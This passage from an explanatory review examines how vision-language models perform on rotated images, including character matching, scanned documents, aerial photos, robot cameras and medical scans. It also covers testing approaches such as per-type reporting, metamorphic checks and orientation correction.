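Some VLMs can run code or image tools while they reason. Such a model could turn, crop or enlarge a rotated character and then look at the result. Qiu and colleagues don't describe giving the models they tested any tools, so the models' scores probably understate what a model with tools could do.

Looking at a rotated copy makes the task easier because the model can then check whether two characters match without having to account for rotation. GPT-5.2 was 98.8% accurate on unrotated Omniglot pairs and 75.6% on rotated ones. If it knew the angle, it could turn the second character back before comparing the two.

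If it didn't know the angle, it would have to try several, and each attempt would be another chance of a false match. In the identity test, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrongly accepted 6.65% of pairs that showed different characters. If it tried nine angles and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0665)^9 \approx 46\%$$

The same calculation gives about 20% for GPT-5.2 and 5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which rejected nearly every rotated copy in the rotation test. Errors on the same pair are probably not independent, so the true figures could be lower. Even so, a model would need to be strict about what it accepts or find the most likely angle first.

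Code could also do the whole comparison. A short program could turn both pictures into black and white, centre the characters, and rotate the first one degree at a time while measuring how much its ink overlaps with the second. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of inked pixels and $R_\theta A$ is the first set after a turn of $\theta$, the best overlap is

$$m = \max_\theta \frac{|R_\theta A \cap B|}{|R_\theta A \cup B|}$$

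In SERGE, $m$ should be high for a true match because both pictures come from the same drawing, so the program would answer yes when $m$ is above some threshold. For shrunken characters, it would first crop each picture to the ink and resize both to the same size, although it couldn't restore strokes lost when a character was shrunk to a tenth of its original size. The VLM only has to write and run the program, not compare the shapes itself.

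Most measured results with image tools come from other tasks. Rasheed and colleagues found that tools made GPT-6 Astra better at counting, reading charts and locating features in medical scans. To count, the model pointed to each object and then counted the points. Using tools raised the cost by 4% to 20%, far less than the highest reasoning settings did.

Automatic tools can turn photographs upright, but they also make errors. *Which Way Is Up?* reports that two such programs corrected 95% to 100% of rotated photographs and wrongly turned 3% to 5% of upright ones. At those rates, a program would wrongly turn more photographs than it corrected in a collection where fewer than about 3% to 5% are rotated. These programs would not help with Glagolitic letters, because they rely on how ordinary scenes look when upright.

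### What a tool adds to a model's own perception

A tool that shows the model a turned picture still leaves the comparison to the model. A program that measures overlap does the comparison itself. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MarrBench*, describe the difference using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let $X$ be the picture, $V$ the views of it that the model looks at, $T$ the result that a tool computes from the pixels, and $Y$ the final answer. In simplified form,

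$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;V) + I(X;T \mid V)$$

The first term on the right is the information the model could have got from the image without the tool, and the second is the information the tool adds. With the overlap program, the second term could be enough for a correct answer even if the vision encoder recorded nothing useful about the characters.

Tang and colleagues designed their benchmark so that the code a model writes has no access to the image's pixels. Within a limit on steps and time, the model can look at a picture repeatedly and crop, enlarge or rotate the view, but it has to draw its answer, such as the outline of an object, based on what it has seen. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of the ten models across the 54 tasks, with 65.2 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2.

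These three models earned 72% to 85% of the available credit for getting the rough content right and 60% to 67% for drawing it accurately. So even the newest models are better at recognising what is in a picture than at reproducing its geometry exactly, although they could also have lost accuracy while writing the drawing code. Most tasks had only one test picture and each model attempted each task once, so small differences between the models mean little.

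Enlarging the view may have helped in at least one case. On a photograph of a circuit board, Gemini 4 Argon looked at 70 views and found both defects, scoring 97.8. Claude Opus 5.5 looked at seven, missed a thin trace and scored 53.7. Each model had one run, and other differences between the models could also explain the difference in scores.

When the goal is to find exact copies of a character in clean scans, it does not matter whether the VLM or an overlap program compares the shapes, though the program may be more reliable. The choice matters more when the two pictures do not line up exactly. If two people draw the same Glagolitic letter, their strokes will differ at every angle, and the program may reject a match that a person would accept. Photographing a page from one side causes a similar problem.

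The model also has to detect when it needs the tool. If it has already classed two characters as different with high confidence, it may answer without checking. A high score with tools therefore doesn't show that the model will do well when it has no tools or doesn't use them.

*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in models that count stacked boxes. The best models often gave the right total but failed at simpler tasks that the total should depend on, such as counting the columns or the visible boxes. Testing a VLM on SERGE with and without tools would separate its own ability to compare shapes from what the tools add. A harder version of the test could use a different person's drawing for the rotated copy, which would make simple pixel overlap much less useful.

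## What the gap means for relying on these models

GPT-5.2 recognises 99% of rotated copies of photographs but only 70% of rotated Omniglot characters, so testing it on photographs alone won't reveal the weaker performance. Users can't spot these errors from individual answers either, because the model writes "No" both when two pictures differ and when it misses a match.

If half of the pairs match, the recall and specificity that Qiu and colleagues report imply that about 1% of GPT-5.2's "no" answers are wrong for photographs and about 27% are wrong for Omniglot characters.

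### When the mix of pictures changes

Suppose an archive searches for rotated duplicates with a system that has 99% recall on photographs and 70% on symbols, which are GPT-5.2's figures rounded. If a share $s$ of the matching pairs shows symbols, the overall miss rate is

$$m = (1-s) \times 1\% + s \times 30\%$$

For 1,000 matching pairs, this gives:

| Share of symbols | Photograph pairs missed | Symbol pairs missed | Overall miss rate |
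|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 8 | 60 | 6.8% |
| 50% | 5 | 150 | 15.5% |

If the archive starts scanning manuscripts and the share of symbols rises from 5% to 50%, the same model's miss rate increases sixfold. Symbols already cause most of the misses at 5%, but the archive has little reason to look into them when overall recall is 97.5%.

False matches could be a bigger nuisance. GPT-5.2 accepted 19% of the non-matching Omniglot pairs, and most pairs in a real search don't match. If 100 of 10,000 character pairs were true matches, the model would find about 70 of those matches and return about 1,890 false ones.

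The example assumes that the archive's pictures are as hard as the benchmark's. Qiu and colleagues warn in their introduction of a "significant risk" in applications such as robotics. They say they did not measure how the weakness affects such applications, so the risk is conjecture for the models they tested.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* warns that the model may misinterpret rotated or upside-down text and images, and that it does less well on text in non-Latin alphabets. Anthropic warns of mistakes on rotated images and on images under 200 pixels, a size that would include the original Omniglot drawings. Neither warning includes an error rate.

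### Scanned pages

Some of the best practical evidence comes from documents. In *Seeing Straight*, Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025) asked models to transcribe 50 English forms and 966 book pages in 11 Indian languages. They tested the pages both upright and spread evenly over twelve orientations, 30 degrees apart. In a third condition, a small separate model estimated each page's orientation and turned it upright before transcription. The table gives the word-level error, roughly the percentage of the text that someone would have to correct.

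| Model | English, upright | English, turned | English, corrected | Indian languages, upright | Indian languages, turned | Indian languages, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 35.0 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 66.4 | 53.7 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 46.5 | 62.8 | 47.2 | 42.0 | 81.5 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 54.4 | 83.5 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 93.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.1 | 79.9 | 38.1 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 83.3 |

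Every model made more errors when the pages were rotated. For the two Gemini models and LLaMA-4, rotation added more errors in the Indian languages than in English. This could be because less familiar scripts are harder to read at an angle, or because the English pages were forms while the others came from books. GPT-4o already made so many errors on upright Indian-language pages that it had little room to get worse.

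Rotating 347 English receipts, only by quarter turns, barely affected Gemini-2.5 Flash, which extracted 70.1% of the required fields correctly from upright receipts and 69.7% from rotated ones. Gemini-2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 46.6%. A team that tested only Flash on receipts could easily conclude that rotation doesn't matter.

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) found a similar weakness with text. Rotating pictures by 30 degrees in each direction made Qwen2.5-VL-7B change its answer at least once for 26% of the questions about documents, compared with 14% in a general set of picture questions.

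Photographing a page from one side distorts it differently, making parallel lines of text seem to converge. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) physically recaptured documents and found this to be one of the hardest conditions.

All the models in the table are old. GPT-6 Astra scores 98.1 on text recognition in Rasheed and colleagues' comparison, about the same as people, but that score doesn't separate turned pages from upright ones.

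### Aerial images

Photographs taken from directly above have no natural upright position, so a drone operator needs the same answer whichever way the drone was facing. *TDBench* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking each of 2,000 questions with the image in four orientations, adjusting words such as "top left" to match. A model got credit for a question only if it was right all four times.

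GPT-4o's score fell from 63.9% when it had to be right in a single orientation to 44.7% when it had to be right in all four. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 75.5% to 57.3%, and the other models lost between 14 and 21 points. Part of the drop comes from losing lucky guesses, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time but almost never four times in a row. If GPT-4o either knew an answer or guessed evenly among four options, losing the lucky guesses would lower its score to about 52%. That leaves roughly 7 of the 19 points for answers that depended on orientation. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same calculation leaves about 10 of 18.

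The size of the drop also depended on the question. GPT-4o's score fell from 97% to 93% on identifying the kind of scene in a picture, but from 66.5% to 41.5% on identifying where objects were relative to each other.

### Tilted robot cameras

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on a simulated robot arm, keeping the tasks the same and changing the equipment. In one condition they twisted the fixed camera in place by 2 to 25 degrees, and in another they moved it to a new position but kept it aimed at the workspace. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over five levels of severity.

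| Model | Normal setup | Camera twisted | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 32.9% | 29.5% |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 86.7% | 74.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 70.1% | 59.0% |

Of the nine models, X-VLA scored highest in the normal setup but second lowest when the camera was rotated. Its normal score predicted its rotated-camera score poorly, just as GPT-5.2's score on photographs is a poor guide to its score on Omniglot.

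OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but had further training on altered scenes, including changed camera views. This helped when the camera moved or twisted, but not when the researchers left the picture unchanged and rotated the direction in which the arm carried out its commands.

These failures differ somewhat from those Qiu and colleagues studied. The twist combined tilting, panning and rolling the camera, the scenes contained ordinary objects, and the model had to turn what it saw into movement.

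There is less evidence from real robots. *SAVLA* (2026) reports a pick-and-place test with the camera view rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, with 20 attempts at each of seven angles. A standard model, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 47.9% of attempts, and one designed to handle rotation succeeded in 57.1%. The difference of about 13 successes in 140 attempts could be due to chance.

### Medical images and engineering drawings

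There is evidence that small rotations of medical images can change a model's answers, but no good estimate of how often. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) rotated scans slightly, to imitate small alignment errors, and collected more than 100 cases each for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3 in which the answer flipped. These cases were selected because the answer flipped, so they don't show how often this happens. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) reports that Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy on medical questions fell by 36.1 points, from 67.0%, when the images were altered, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of rotation.

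The gap seems most likely to matter for engineering drawings. Their lines and symbols are often unfamiliar outside the trade, and a symbol's direction can carry meaning. For example, reversing a diode in a circuit diagram reverses the direction in which current can flow. *From Drawings to Decisions* (2025) reports that general text-recognition models often struggle with real drawings, which include rotated symbols, unusual fonts and complex layouts. Its own system locates the annotations with a detector that accounts for rotation, then uses a VLM to read them. *Enginuity* (2026) tested frontier VLMs on 494 diagrams from US military service manuals. The models found between 61% and 87% of the components but described them poorly. Neither result shows how much worse a VLM does when the same drawing is rotated, so the size of the effect for drawings is still conjecture.

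### Reporting results by type of picture

The simplest safeguard is to measure recall and specificity separately for each type of picture. In the archive example, a test of 200 matching pairs with 5% symbols would contain only ten symbol pairs. The system would miss about three of these and two of the photograph pairs, and the overall recall of 97.5% would look fine. A separate test of 100 symbol pairs would measure symbol recall at about 70%, give or take 9 points. The archive could then use the miss-rate formula to estimate how its miss rate would change with a different mix of pictures.

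Collecting and labelling enough pairs of each type takes the most effort. The types can also be too broad. GPT-5.2 recognised rotated Malayalam characters much more often than Braille ones, and a single score for "symbols" would not show this difference. An archive with a new script should test models on that script.

If a model scores badly on one type of pair, people can check those pairs. Participants in Qiu and colleagues' human test took less than three seconds per pair on average, so one person could check 1,000 pairs in under an hour, not counting breaks. For exact copies in clean scans, a program that measures overlap would take even less work.

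### Asking again about altered copies

Labelled tests require someone to know the right answers. Metamorphic testing avoids this by changing the input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer. A photograph of a fish still shows a fish when rotated five degrees, so a model that changes its answer must have been wrong at least once, even if nobody knows the right answer.

Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, applied this to robots that collect rubbish under water, working with the certification company DNV. Their program combines rotations of up to 5 degrees, zooms between 0.7 and 1.3 and four other changes, and searches for the smallest combination that alters the model's output. They tried it on only 30 images with two older models, BLIP and CLIP. A changed output is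 also not always an error, because zooming in may push a fish out of the frame and change the correct count.

A user can run the same check on live questions and distrust any answer that changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues' results show how well this works for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about photographs. They made 27 altered copies of each picture, with small shifts, crops, rescaling, 30-degree rotations and distracting text. The model gave the same answer every time for 71% of the questions and was right on 88% of those, compared with 78.7% overall. For 1,000 questions, this works out as:

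| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on every copy | 625 | 85 |
| Answer changed at least once | 162 | 128 |

The check would catch 128 of the 213 wrong answers and miss the other 40%. It would also wrongly flag 162 right answers. A full check takes 28 calls to the model instead of one, though a user could use only three or four copies and catch fewer errors.

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B answered no to almost every question about rotated copies, so it would pass nearly any check that only measures agreement. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, found a similar problem with chest X-rays. When they reworded questions without changing the meaning, nine VLMs changed their answers between 3% and 37% of the time. But some of the models also stayed consistent without the X-ray, so they were probably relying on the question alone.

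Adding checks where the answer should change would expose such models. If a model classifies two characters as different, the user can replace the second with an exact copy of the first, and the model's answer should change to "same". If a model estimates an angle, rotating the picture another 30 degrees should add 30 degrees to the estimate. Blanking out the picture also helps, since a model that remains just as confident is not using it.

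### Turning pictures upright first

Goswami and colleagues' results are a good reason to correct a document's orientation before a VLM reads it. Their corrector picked the right orientation out of twelve for 49 of the 50 English forms and about 97% of the Indian pages. It has 304 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and takes half a second per page on an Nvidia H100 processor.

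Asking the VLM to find the orientation itself worked much worse. Gemini-2.5 Pro was right on 24% of the forms and 22% of the Indian pages. The voting method that Niu and colleagues tried on photographs would take twelve calls per page, one for each possible orientation.

Correction brought GPT-4o and LLaMA-4 back to roughly their upright error rates in both sets, but it did not do so for the Gemini models on Indian pages. Gemini-2.5 Flash still had an error of 53.7 after correction, compared with 35.0 on upright pages. The corrector's mistakes could explain at most about 2 points of that gap, even if Flash got every word wrong on the 3% of pages left at the wrong angle. The cause of the rest is unclear, but the gap is a reason to measure the whole system after adding a corrector.

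The corrector failed mostly on pages where text covered little of the area or sat off-centre, which is common in drawings. It also works in steps of 30 degrees, so it can't fully straighten a page tilted by 15 degrees. Turning the page upright doesn't help with a symbol that the draughtsman drew at an angle, or with an isolated character whose upright position is unknown.

### Using harder non-matching pairs

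To test whether a model compares shapes, an evaluator needs non-matching pairs that look alike or share a name, such as sketches of two different giraffes or a character and its mirror image.

NaturalBench, one of the question sets that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, follows a similar principle. It pairs each question with two photographs that call for different answers, so a model that ignores the picture can't get both right. An evaluator could score rotation the same way, giving credit only when a model accepts a rotated copy and rejects its lookalike. A model that always said no would then score zero, and random guessing would score 25%.

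To make such pairs, someone has to find or draw the lookalikes and confirm that people can tell them apart. Mirror images don't work for symmetrical characters such as a printed capital A, which looks the same in a mirror apart from the thickness of its strokes. Hard pairs also produce a higher rate of false matches than users will see in practice, where most non-matching pairs are easy, so an archive that wants to predict its error rate also needs a random sample of its own pairs.
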